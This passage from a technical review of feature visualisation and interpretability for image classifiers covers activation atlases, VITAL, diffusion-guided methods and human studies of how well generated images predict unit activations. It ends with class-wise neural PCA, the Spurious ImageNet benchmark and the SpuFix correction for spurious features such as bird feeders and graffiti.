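1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class and record 4,096 activations from a late layer for each.
2. Arrange the photographs on a flat map so that those with similar activations lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, which gives a blurry image.
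5. Run activation maximisation from each blurry image.

This produced separate pictures of produce, a storefront and a scene with a cashier. The network scored some of the produce pictures higher for another class than for "grocery store", labelling one "custard apple" and another "fig". Many real training photographs of the class are ambiguous in the same way because they show little except rows of fruit.

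The starting image supplies some of the content, especially the colours and the layout, but the search can replace what it shows. When the search started from an image of a stuffed or cut-open bell pepper, it produced a whole one. Stuffing may have little effect on the "bell pepper" score, or whole peppers may be so common in the training photographs that the search tends towards them. For the class "reel", a search that started from a photograph containing a fish added more fish rather than a fishing reel, which suggests that fish raised the "reel" score.

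The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand, so ten pictures do not mean that a class has ten facets. Units in the first two hidden layers showed no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the pictures for a unit differed more and more, at first in pose and colour and, in later layers, in the number and kind of objects.

*Feature Visualization* looks for facets without using photographs as starting points. It optimises several images together and rewards them for being different. For each image it computes a matrix G. The entry G_ij multiplies the maps of units i and j position by position and adds up the products, which records how strongly two patterns occur together. The diversity term for images a, b and so on is

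D = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two matrices written out as vectors. It equals 1 when they record the same mixture of patterns. The algorithm maximises the activations and D together.

Unit 143 in mixed4a shows why it helps to optimise several diverse images for a unit. A single optimised image contains eyes and downward curves, so the unit seems to respond to the top of a dog's head. But some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has upward curves, which suggests that the unit responds mostly to the texture of dog fur. Photographs that excite the unit support this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble fur. For a unit in mixed5a, the diverse images show several types of ball, a wider variety than in the single image.

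Pushing the images to differ can also create differences that don't matter to the unit's response, such as stray eyes. It also doesn't necessarily give each facet its own picture, with a soccer ball in one and a tennis ball in another. Diverse images are therefore best treated as guesses to check against photographs, as in the fur example.

### Activation atlases

An activation atlas applies feature visualisation to a whole layer instead of one unit. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* used a program called UMAP to arrange the activation vectors from a million photographs on a flat map, with similar vectors close together. The researchers then laid a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell.

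For each average v, they generated an image whose own activation vector h pointed in nearly the same direction. The objective was

(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n

This is the dot product of the two vectors multiplied by the n-th power of the cosine of the angle between them. A larger n gives more weight to matching the right mixture of units and less to activating them strongly. The researchers also estimated how much each cell's activations raised each class's logit, so the atlas shows which classes a pattern supports.

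Comparing two classes in an atlas can reveal unexpected evidence. One pattern that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" was round, shiny and metallic, and was also strong evidence for "steam locomotive". The network probably used it to detect air tanks. Another pattern matched both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a great white shark.

The researchers tested this by pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top label became "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it became "baseball". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 training photographs each, and the label changed to the intended class in about two cases out of five. They had used the atlas to choose patches they expected to work, so the rate is a poor guide to the effect of typical objects. But the result is good evidence that these parts of the atlas reflect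 how the network computes its scores, which the pictures alone could not establish.

An atlas shows only combinations of activations that occur in the sampled photographs, and averaging over large grid cells can hide important ones. The layout also changes with the settings of the mapping program. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which applies these methods to images of tissue, therefore warns against treating the pictures as faithful reconstructions of how a network decides.

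### Matching real photographs: VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations produced by reference images instead of maximising the activation. For a class, the references are random training photographs of it. For a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that excite it most. For every unit in a few layers, VITAL sorts the activations by size and averages them over the references. It then adjusts the generated image until its sorted activations match these averages. This discourages repetition, because if a typical photograph strongly excites an eye detector at two positions, an image with twenty eyes is a poor match.

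Görgün and colleagues tested whether the network each picture came from assigned it the intended class, and whether CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, did the same. The table gives the percentage correct for two of the five networks. DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics, doesn't work on vision transformers.

| Source of the pictures | ResNet-50: same network | ResNet-50: CLIP | Vision transformer (ViT-L-16): same network | Vision transformer (ViT-L-16): CLIP |
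|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 64.8 |

The CLIP results are more informative because VITAL did not use CLIP to make the pictures. In a study of 58 people, participants also found VITAL's pictures easier to understand. MACO's low scores are harder to interpret. A picture can raise its own class's logit and still raise another class's logit more. But in Fel and colleagues' tests, other networks recognised at least 82% of the pictures MACO made from a similar ResNet. The two teams used different image sizes and slightly different networks, so MACO's results probably depend a lot on the settings.

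VITAL's realism comes partly from the reference photographs. If most photographs of dumbbells include an arm, matching their activations will favour an arm even if the class score ignores it. Units inside the network have the same problem, and grass might appear in the picture of a beak detector. Görgün and colleagues reduced it for these units by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the target unit. Their standard class pictures don't use this weighting, so an arm in one of them would be stronger evidence about the photographs than about the classifier's category.

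### Generators guided by diffusion models

Diffusion models have replaced older generators in much of this work. A diffusion model makes an image from noise by removing a little of the noise at each step, often guided by a text prompt. *DiG-IN* (2023) used Stable Diffusion, first finding the object name whose pictures most strongly activated a unit, then optimising the generation process to activate the unit further. Prompts alone did not strongly activate highly specialised units, which suggests that object names miss part of what these units respond to.

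*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises the wording of an image prompt. A language model fills the gaps in the prompt, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the classifier scores the image. The gradient passes back through all three networks to change the words and raise the score. The process takes about ten minutes per class.

The researchers tested 30 ImageNet classes, with 100 images for each, and scored how well the images activated the target.

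| Source of the prompt | 15 classes with core features | 15 classes with spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 86 | 43 |
| DiffExplainer | 48 | 33 |
| DEXTER | 88 | 63 |

DiffExplainer is an earlier method that optimises the prompt as a list of numbers instead of words. For core features, which belong to the object itself, the class name worked about as well as DEXTER. The search helped mainly with spurious features, which makes sense because a class name already specifies the object but not its surroundings. Scores varied widely between classes, so the 20-point gain is a rough figure.

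The words make the result easy to read, but Stable Diffusion fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. A prompt about sled dogs will probably produce snow whether or not the classifier uses snow. Carnemolla and colleagues checked for a related bias by starting the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the search still found features of the right class. This shows that the starting word matters little, but it doesn't test the effect of details that Stable Diffusion adds.

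Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, dropped the prompt. They argue that the single most exciting image is often an extreme case, unlike the images that normally excite a feature. Their method, EnergyDPS, instead draws samples from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β a(x))

where p(x) is how likely the diffusion model is to produce image x, and β sets how strongly the activation a(x) counts. At each step of noise removal, the method predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation on it, and nudges the image in that direction.

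Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 sparse features from DINOv3, a vision model trained without class labels, after tuning all three methods to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.9, against 1.9 for MACO and 2.0 for DiffExplainer. Matching the activations makes this comparison fairer than most, but the ratings don't measure whether the concept is the right one. EnergyDPS is also slower than direct optimisation, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favouring natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to.

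Another experiment guided the image towards matching a text description as well as activating the feature. Strengthening the text guidance changed the pictures markedly, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different images can activate the same feature about equally, and the added guidance determines which of them appears.

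## How well feature visualisations predict what units do

An easy way to find photographs that strongly activate a unit is to run the network on a dataset and keep the images that activate the unit most. *Feature Visualization* argues for generating an image instead, because optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. The photographs that activate it most will show whole dogs, and a viewer can't tell from them that the snout and ears are irrelevant. An image optimised from noise should contain mainly what raised the activation, so it should show eyes without the rest of the dog. If so, people who have seen the generated image should predict the unit's behaviour better than those who have seen the photographs. Several groups have tested this since 2020.

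### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on units inside a network, using InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very weakly. The references were either all photographs or all images generated with the Fourier method. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the unit's activation range, and picked the one that activated it strongly, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

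Ten people took part in the first experiment. Without reference images, they scored close to chance. They were more accurate with photographs than with generated images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 people, also varied the number of reference images.

| References | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (first experiment) | 82% | 92% |
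| Nine strongest and nine weakest (second experiment) | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest only (second experiment) | 64% | 73% |

Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Accuracy was only slightly higher for hand-picked units than for random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This gives little support to critics' suspicion that published visualisations show only the clearest units, but with so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

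The generated images clearly carry some information about the unit. The comparison with photographs is harder to interpret because the two test photographs were also extreme examples from the same dataset, so a participant could match a dog to a dog without knowing which part of the dog mattered. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to predict how units behave on natural images, which is a good defence of the task as a measure of usefulness. But in this task, recognising a feature that merely appears alongside the cause of a unit's response helps about as much as recognising the cause itself, so the task can't show which kind of image helps people tell the two apart.

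### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which knowing what activates a unit should help more. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering part of it. They placed the square in one copy to make the activation as low as possible, and in the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew that a unit responded to eyes should choose the copy with the eyes visible.

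The researchers used data from five groups of 50 crowd workers, each with different references:

- nine generated images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four generated images
- photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch
- no references

Crowd workers chose correctly 67% of the time with generated images, 66–67% with each of the other three kinds of reference, and 60% with none. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores. Always choosing the copy of the photograph that hid less of the main object was right about 63% of the time. The references therefore added little to what people could guess from the photograph alone.

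This is the most direct test of the claim in *Feature Visualization*, and it found no advantage for generated images. But the test was coarse, because on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels the square would cover about 16% of the area, enough to hide a dog's eyes and much of its face together. If the particular advantage of a generated image is that it separates the eyes from the face, this task would often fail to detect it. In some trials the two copies also differed little in activation, and people tended to do worse on those. The result is good evidence against a large advantage but weaker evidence against one in fine detail.

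### More networks and harder choices

Both studies used InceptionV1, the network researchers had originally tuned the Fourier method for. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the two-photograph task to nine networks and 767 units in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers, and about 76,000 responses passed their quality checks.

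Units were no clearer in larger networks or in networks trained on more images, even though a network with more units has less need to pack several features into each. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million adjustable numbers, and their training sets from about a million images to 400 million. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network, and two of the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse than GoogLeNet.

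Generated images were less helpful than photographs for every network tested, including an adversarially robust ResNet-50, which was trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. Robust training did make the generated images significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, as earlier work had suggested it might.

For two of the networks, the researchers then made the choice harder by keeping the same references but drawing the test photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very end of the range. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were generated images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than nearly all others. People therefore seem to learn little about how a unit responds to less extreme images from references at the extreme end of its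 range. Those less extreme images make up almost all of a classifier's input.

Even the scores on the easy version overstate what people understood. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated that version for two of the networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range. These carry almost no information about what the unit responds to, so accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50%. It was 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably because participants could still use the weakly activating references to rule out one of the two photographs.

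This boost differs between networks, so raw scores are a poor way to compare them. The ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, but the vision transformer scores higher when each is measured from its own baseline. The comparison between generated images and photographs is less affected. When Borowski and colleagues showed participants only one strongly activating image, with no weakly activating references to help, they still scored 9 points higher with photographs than with generated images.

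### Newer methods and newer tests

Most of these experiments used the Fourier method, but pictures from newer methods help people more. Fel and colleagues gave a version of the covering task to 174 people, using pictures from three networks. People who saw pictures made with MACO, a newer method, were correct significantly more often than people who saw Fourier pictures. People who saw Fourier pictures did not do significantly better than people who saw none.

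The study had no group that saw photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO would do as well as photographs. It also tested only output units, each of which stands for one class. A participant who recognised the class from the picture could choose the copy in which more of that object was visible, so part of MACO's advantage may come from making the class easier to recognise.

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 participants to rate how well a picture matched a class name, rate how well a picture matched the image patches that most activated a unit, and describe a picture in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The median similarity between the descriptions and the true class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for other methods, where 1 is the closest possible match. The second task somewhat favours VITAL, because VITAL builds its pictures to match the activations of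 such patches. Participants did not have to predict an activation in any of the three tasks, though VITAL also came first in an additional multiple-choice test modelled on the earlier experiments.

VITAL relies on photographs, so its pictures may be easier to recognise partly because they contain more of what optimisation was meant to remove, namely things that merely appear alongside what a unit responds to.

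Colin and colleagues also designed two tasks in which participants saw a MACO picture of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. Neither task involved choosing between two photographs. The features were directions that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers, and the analysis covered 377 participants.

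On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the median score ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the network. People can therefore learn something useful from the three kinds of evidence together, but the design doesn't show how much the generated picture contributed. Scores were highest for a transformer trained on labelled photographs and lowest for DINOv2, which was trained without labels. Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though their descriptions of the same feature agreed least, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

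Features that were active in a small, well-defined part of the image were easier to understand. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between this property and the clicking score was 0.91. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had looked for a similar relationship among single units and found no reliable one. Six networks are too few to settle the question, and the two studies used different features and tasks.

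Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduced an automatic score, which correlates well with the human results. According to Colin and colleagues, the score uses the visual similarity of images in place of human choices, and the differences it finds between networks come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

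### Whether generated images take the same path through the network

A generated image and a photograph can both produce a high score for a class while activating different units in earlier layers. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for this in InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class with the Fourier method and compared its activations with those of photographs, layer by layer.

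For each layer they calculated how similarly two images rank the activations, using Spearman's rank correlation. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class (r_same), for pairs from different classes (r_diff), and for a photograph paired with the generated image of its class (r_gen). They then rescaled the result:

s = (r_gen − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

The score s is 1 when the generated image resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 when it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. It was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

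Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a generated image may differ from photographs in simple properties such as edges and colours, but argue that the network should at least process it like a photograph in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. A mismatch there is a serious problem for anyone who uses such an image to explain how the network builds a class from its parts.

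This conclusion is too broad, though. The check covered one method, one network and only the output units. In the earliest layers, photographs of the same class are probably not much more alike than photographs of different classes, so a low score there means little. People who saw generated images also predicted responses to photographs better than chance, at least on the easy task. That would be hard to explain if the generated images were unrelated to natural ones.

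Someone who can alter a network can also make its visualisations misleading while leaving its behaviour on photographs almost unchanged.

### What the highest point of a function reveals

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a visualisation could guarantee if the optimisation worked perfectly. A unit can be treated as a function f that assigns an activation to every image. Perfect visualisation would supply the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with their values, f_max and f_min. They asked how well someone could use this information to predict f(x) for a new image x.

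Guessing the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every image keeps the error within half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no strategy can guarantee a smaller maximum error, even for someone who knows that f is a unit in a neural network trained to minimise its errors on a dataset. For any such unit, another possible unit has the same highest and lowest points but differs so much elsewhere that the prediction for some image will be off by at least half the range.

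Two units can have identical feature visualisations but respond differently to other images. Suppose units A and B both reach their maximum of 1 on the same picture of a dog's face and their minimum of 0 on the same grey image. When shown a pair of eyes without a face, A outputs 0.1 and B outputs 0.9. The visualisations show only the images that produce the maximum and minimum, so they can't reveal that B responds strongly to eyes alone.

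A similar proof covers a much easier question, whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Visualisation can guarantee an answer only with strong extra knowledge about the function, such as a low limit on how quickly the activation can change between similar images.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee of accurate predictions, but they don't show that predictions usually fail. Trained networks may well behave more regularly than the worst case allows. Only experiments can show how much more regularly, and the steep fall in accuracy at the 99th percentile is not encouraging.

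### Using a picture as a hypothesis

Defenders of feature visualisation can fairly answer that they never offered it as proof. *Feature Visualization* warned that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding on its own, and used photographs to check a guess that a unit responded to dog fur. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a theory about it, and always with other methods, including dataset examples.

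An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems gives another reason for this restriction. Researchers adjust their visualisation methods until the pictures make sense to them, so a clear picture is weak evidence that the unit itself has a clear meaning. The essay compares visualisation to exploratory data analysis, which can suggest a hypothesis but needs a separate test to confirm it. The human experiments avoid much of this problem because they score people's predictions against the network's measured activations.

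Photographs can show what excites a unit strongly, moderately or hardly at all, whereas images generated by optimisation usually show only the extremes. But generated images can show combinations that the dataset lacks, such as eyes without a dog, and so suggest experiments that the photographs would not. In the 2021 covering task, however, a mixed set of references worked no better than either kind alone. Any benefit from combining them probably comes from using one kind to test an idea suggested by the other.

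The picture of a dumbbell with an arm from Google's 2015 post shows only that an image with those contents gave "dumbbell" a high score. This makes it plausible that the arm contributes to the score, but the picture doesn't show how much an arm adds in an ordinary photograph, or whether the arm would be enough without the dumbbell. The absence of something from the picture, such as a gym floor, also doesn't show that the network ignores it. Anyone with access to the network can test the arm's effect by covering it in real photographs and measuring how much the score changes.

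## Which features add up to one class's score

A logit is a sum, so anyone with access to the network can list how much each feature adds to the score for "hummingbird". The list is hard to read because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features for 1,000 classes, and many respond to several unrelated things. Neuhaus and colleagues regroup the sum into components that are easier to recognise. Their method, class-wise neural PCA, takes one class at a time and applies principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most.

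### Regrouping the sum

For a class k, the method has four steps:

1. Multiply each penultimate feature by the class's weight for it. This gives the vector ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The entries of ψ_k(x) and the constant b_k add up to the logit.
2. Compute this vector for every training photograph of the class, and take the average, ψ̄_k.
3. Find the direction v_1 along which the photographs differ most from the average, then the direction v_2 of greatest remaining variance at right angles to v_1, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix C = Σ_s (ψ_k(x_s) − ψ̄_k)(ψ_k(x_s) − ψ̄_k)ᵀ, where s runs over the training photographs of the class.
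4. For a photograph x, measure how far it lies from the average along each direction, and multiply by the sum of that direction's entries:

α_l(x) = ⟨1, v_l⟩ ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

Here ⟨a, b⟩ is the dot product and 1 is a vector of ones. The directions are at right angles and there are as many of them as features, so together they rebuild ψ_k(x) exactly. Adding up the entries then gives the logit:

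f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + ⟨1, ψ̄_k⟩ + b_k

The last two terms together equal the average logit of the class's training photographs, which is the same for every x. Each α_l(x) is therefore how much component l raises or lowers the score compared with that average.

In an invented example, a "hummingbird" class with a constant of zero uses plumage, red plastic and yellow feeding ports as its three features. Its four training photographs have the weighted features (5, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0), (4, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 3). Their average is (4, 1, 1), so the average logit is 6. The first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, is (0, 1, 1)/√2. Along it, plastic and ports rise together, as they would when a feeder is in view. Along the second, (0, 1, −1)/√2, one rises as the other falls. The third is (1, 0, 0), plumage alone. The table applies these components to three new photographs.

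| Photograph | Weighted features | Feeder | Plastic against ports | Plumage | Average logit | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, no feeder | (5, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Feeder, no bird | (0, 4, 4) | 6 | 0 | −4 | 6 | 8 |
| Bird at a feeder | (5, 4, 4) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 13 |

In this toy network, an empty feeder scores higher than a bird. The −2 in the first row means only that the photograph shows less of a feeder than the average training photograph. The middle component contributes nothing to any photograph's score, because its effects through the plastic and the ports cancel out. A component can therefore have high variance without being important for the score.

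### From components to spurious features

To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a plain grey image and change it in 200 steps to maximise α_l. They limit the total change to a length of 30, which lets each colour value in a 224-by-224 image move by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They use an adversarially robust ResNet-50 because an ordinary network would produce noise.

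They optimised a separate image to raise each of the 128 components with the greatest variance in a class, then kept the ten images to which the network gave the highest probability for that class. If an image gets a high probability when only one component is being raised, that component can probably produce it without much help from the others.

A machine-learning researcher then looked at the ten components of every class. A component counted as spurious if it met three conditions:

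- the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object
- the five training photographs with the highest α_l all showed the same thing
- heatmaps placed most of the activation outside the object

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person checked them and kept 322, spread over 233 of the 1,000 classes.

For "hummingbird", the second component was the bird feeder. The image generated for this component showed a feeder and no bird, but the network classified it as a hummingbird with almost 100% confidence. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in 15% of the class's training photographs and part of one in another 15%. So a feature can become strong evidence for a class even if most of the class's training photographs don't show it.

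The researchers looked for real photographs that showed a feeder but no hummingbird. They sorted the nine million pictures in the public collection OpenImages by α_l and kept those that the robust network and three ordinary ones all labelled "hummingbird". Many of these showed red flowers. The generated image also has flower-like features, which makes sense because parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate flowers. OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, so they also searched the photo site Flickr.

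Neuhaus and colleagues show ten pictures for each of four classes. The table gives the lowest and highest values in each set of ten.

| Class | What the pictures show instead | Contribution of the component to the logit | Probability of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder | 2.9 to 5.9 | 0.78 to 0.94 |
| Freight car | Graffiti | 2.2 to 4.0 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| Koala | Eucalyptus and other plants | 2.2 to 3.5 | 0.36 to 0.74 |
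| Fireboat | Water jet | 1.8 to 2.3 | 0.53 to 0.84 |

Five random training photographs of hummingbirds had feeder contributions between −1.0 and 2.2, yet all received a probability of at least 0.93. The network evidently recognises the bird as well, and the feeder is an additional way to reach the same label.

The researchers chose these pictures because the networks misclassified them. In a smaller check, they collected ten feeder photographs without using any network to choose them, and the robust network labelled six of them "hummingbird". The true error rate could be much lower or higher, since the sample is so small, but the error is clearly not confined to rare pictures.

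Because of the feeder, the graffiti and the plants, the network applies a category to pictures that don't belong in it. Almost all of ImageNet's test photographs show an object from one of its classes, so an accuracy test would probably miss this error. But the network sometimes makes the error even when the picture shows an object from another class. It labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird" and a grasshopper among leaves "koala", although ImageNet has classes for both insects.

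Water jets cause a different problem because they appear in photographs of two classes, "fireboat" and "fountain". They are more common with fireboats, so a jet raises the network's score for "fireboat", and the network mislabels many fountains. This error does lower measured accuracy.

Editing photographs gives more direct evidence of cause. Neuhaus and colleagues used a diffusion model to increase a chosen spurious component in photographs. The model added graffiti, but no recognisable part of a freight car, to a picture of a stone wall, and the network's top label changed from "stone wall" to "freight car". However, the edits were also optimised directly to raise the new class's probability, so they may have added other evidence that people can't see.

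The "athlete" feature that Neuhaus and colleagues found for "dumbbell" was the class's fifth component, and it seems to cover a whole person exercising, not only an arm. About a third of the 100 features the team chose for further tests are people or parts of people, including bent arms for "hair spray", bare arms for "potter's wheel" and a baby for "cradle".

### Scoring other classifiers

Spurious ImageNet is a test set based on those 100 features, one per class. It has 75 pictures for each feature, all showing the feature without the class's object. For each class, the test compares the probabilities a classifier gives that class on these pictures with those it gives on ImageNet validation photographs of the object.

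The score is the area under the curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen photograph of the object gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen picture of the accompaniment. A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that couldn't tell the two sets apart would score 0.5. The table gives the average over the 100 classes for some of the classifiers Neuhaus and colleagues tested in 2023. Its last column shows the effect of SpuFix, a correction the team developed.

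| Classifier | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
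| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | – | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| ViT-L (CLIP) | Two billion captioned images, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Every classifier trained only on the standard 1,000 classes relied on these features to some extent, including networks that Neuhaus and colleagues had not used to find them. They conclude that the problem lies mainly in the training set. That seems right, but the robust ResNet-50's very low score probably exaggerates its weakness relative to the others, because the team used that network's components and predictions to choose the pictures.

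Training first on ImageNet-21k, the larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, helped considerably. Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some accompaniments, such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network is trained to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. But the second round of training on the 1,000 classes usually removed part of the gain, as it did for both networks in the table. The scores of two Swin transformers rose instead, from 0.808 to 0.877 and from 0.820 to 0.898.

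Accuracy is only a rough guide to these scores. A ResNet-101 was slightly more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 (82.8% against 81.2%), but its mean AUC was much lower (0.748 against 0.851). Vision transformers had no clear advantage over convolutional networks.

A model can have a high AUC and still make frequent errors, because AUC depends only on how the two sets of pictures rank. For "quill", whose accompanying feature is handwriting, a ConvNeXt-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k had an AUC of 0.93. It still labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting "quill", but it gave real quills even higher probabilities. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69, and the model labelled all 75 pictures of ice hockey players without a puck "puck". A puck takes up very little of a photograph and is sometimes not visible, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned the object.

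### Subtracting the feeder with SpuFix

Once someone has identified a spurious component, the regrouped sum offers a simple correction. SpuFix subtracts the component's contribution whenever it is positive:

f_k^SpuFix(x) = f_k(x) − Σ_{l in S_k} max(α_l(x), 0)

S_k is the set of spurious components of class k. In the toy example, the logit falls from 8 to 2 for the empty feeder and from 13 to 7 for the bird at the feeder, but stays at 5 for the bird without a feeder. Every bird now scores higher than the empty feeder. The correction needs no new labels or retraining.

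For the robust ResNet-50, it raised the AUC of "bookshop" from 0.33 to 0.93 and that of "flagpole" from 0.28 to 0.82. The low starting value for "flagpole" means that the network usually gave an American flag without a pole a higher "flagpole" probability than a real flagpole. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 percentage points. Neuhaus and colleagues see some of this loss as an improvement, since the object isn't visible in some test photographs of classes such as "balance beam", and the network had been right about them only because of the surroundings.

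SpuFix and Spurious ImageNet both depend on the values of α_l, which could make the correction look better than it is. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore repeated the test on ten photographs per class that they had collected without using a network.

| Class and accompaniment | Wrong label before | Wrong label after | Mean probability before | Mean probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, feeder | 6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
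| Gondola, buildings and canal | 8 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole, American flag | 7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

So the correction works outside the benchmark, at least for these three classes, but it works less well on other networks. To transfer it, the researchers look for a direction in the new network's weighted features that varies with α_l over the class's training photographs, then subtract the positive part along that direction. The match is imperfect, and most of the gains in AUC were below 0.02. Correcting a network after training may be less effective than changing its training data.

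### Single units and combinations of units

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) had already searched all 1,000 classes for spurious features, using single units instead of components. For each class, it ranked units by their weighted activation, w_kj φ(x)_j, averaged over the training photographs that the network assigned to the class. Five people then judged whether the heatmaps for each of the top five units lay on or off the object, and the majority decided. This produced 630 spurious features in 357 classes, compared with 322 in 233 classes from neural PCA.

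The two counts measure different things. Neuhaus and colleagues counted only harmful spurious features, meaning those that can trigger the label without the object. The spurious feature had to dominate an image generated from a grey starting image, and both of their labellers had to agree. Singla and Feizi counted any feature outside the object that the network used, whether or not it could trigger the label by itself. The two teams also examined different robust networks.

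Ranking by the average also selects features present in most photographs of a class, whereas ranking by variance can find features that are strong in a minority of them. In the toy example, plumage averages 4, while plastic and ports average 1 each, but the feeder is the direction of greatest variance. The five units that *Salient ImageNet* examined for "hummingbird" did not include one for the real feeder, which is visible in 15% of the photographs. That study reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "freight car", "koala" and "dumbbell".

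Several single units can also respond to the same or similar photographs. For "badger", three of the top five units had the same five strongest photographs. For "groom", four of the five units responded to very similar photographs, but the vote classified three as spurious and one as core. Components must be at right angles to each other, which makes such repetition less common. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied neural PCA to Singla and Feizi's own network, the top components for "groom" included separate ones for the bride, the ceiling lights, and trees and bushes.

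However, PCA requires its components to be at right angles, and the real causes need not be. If feeders and red flowers often appear together, PCA may merge them into one component, as seems to have happened for "hummingbird".

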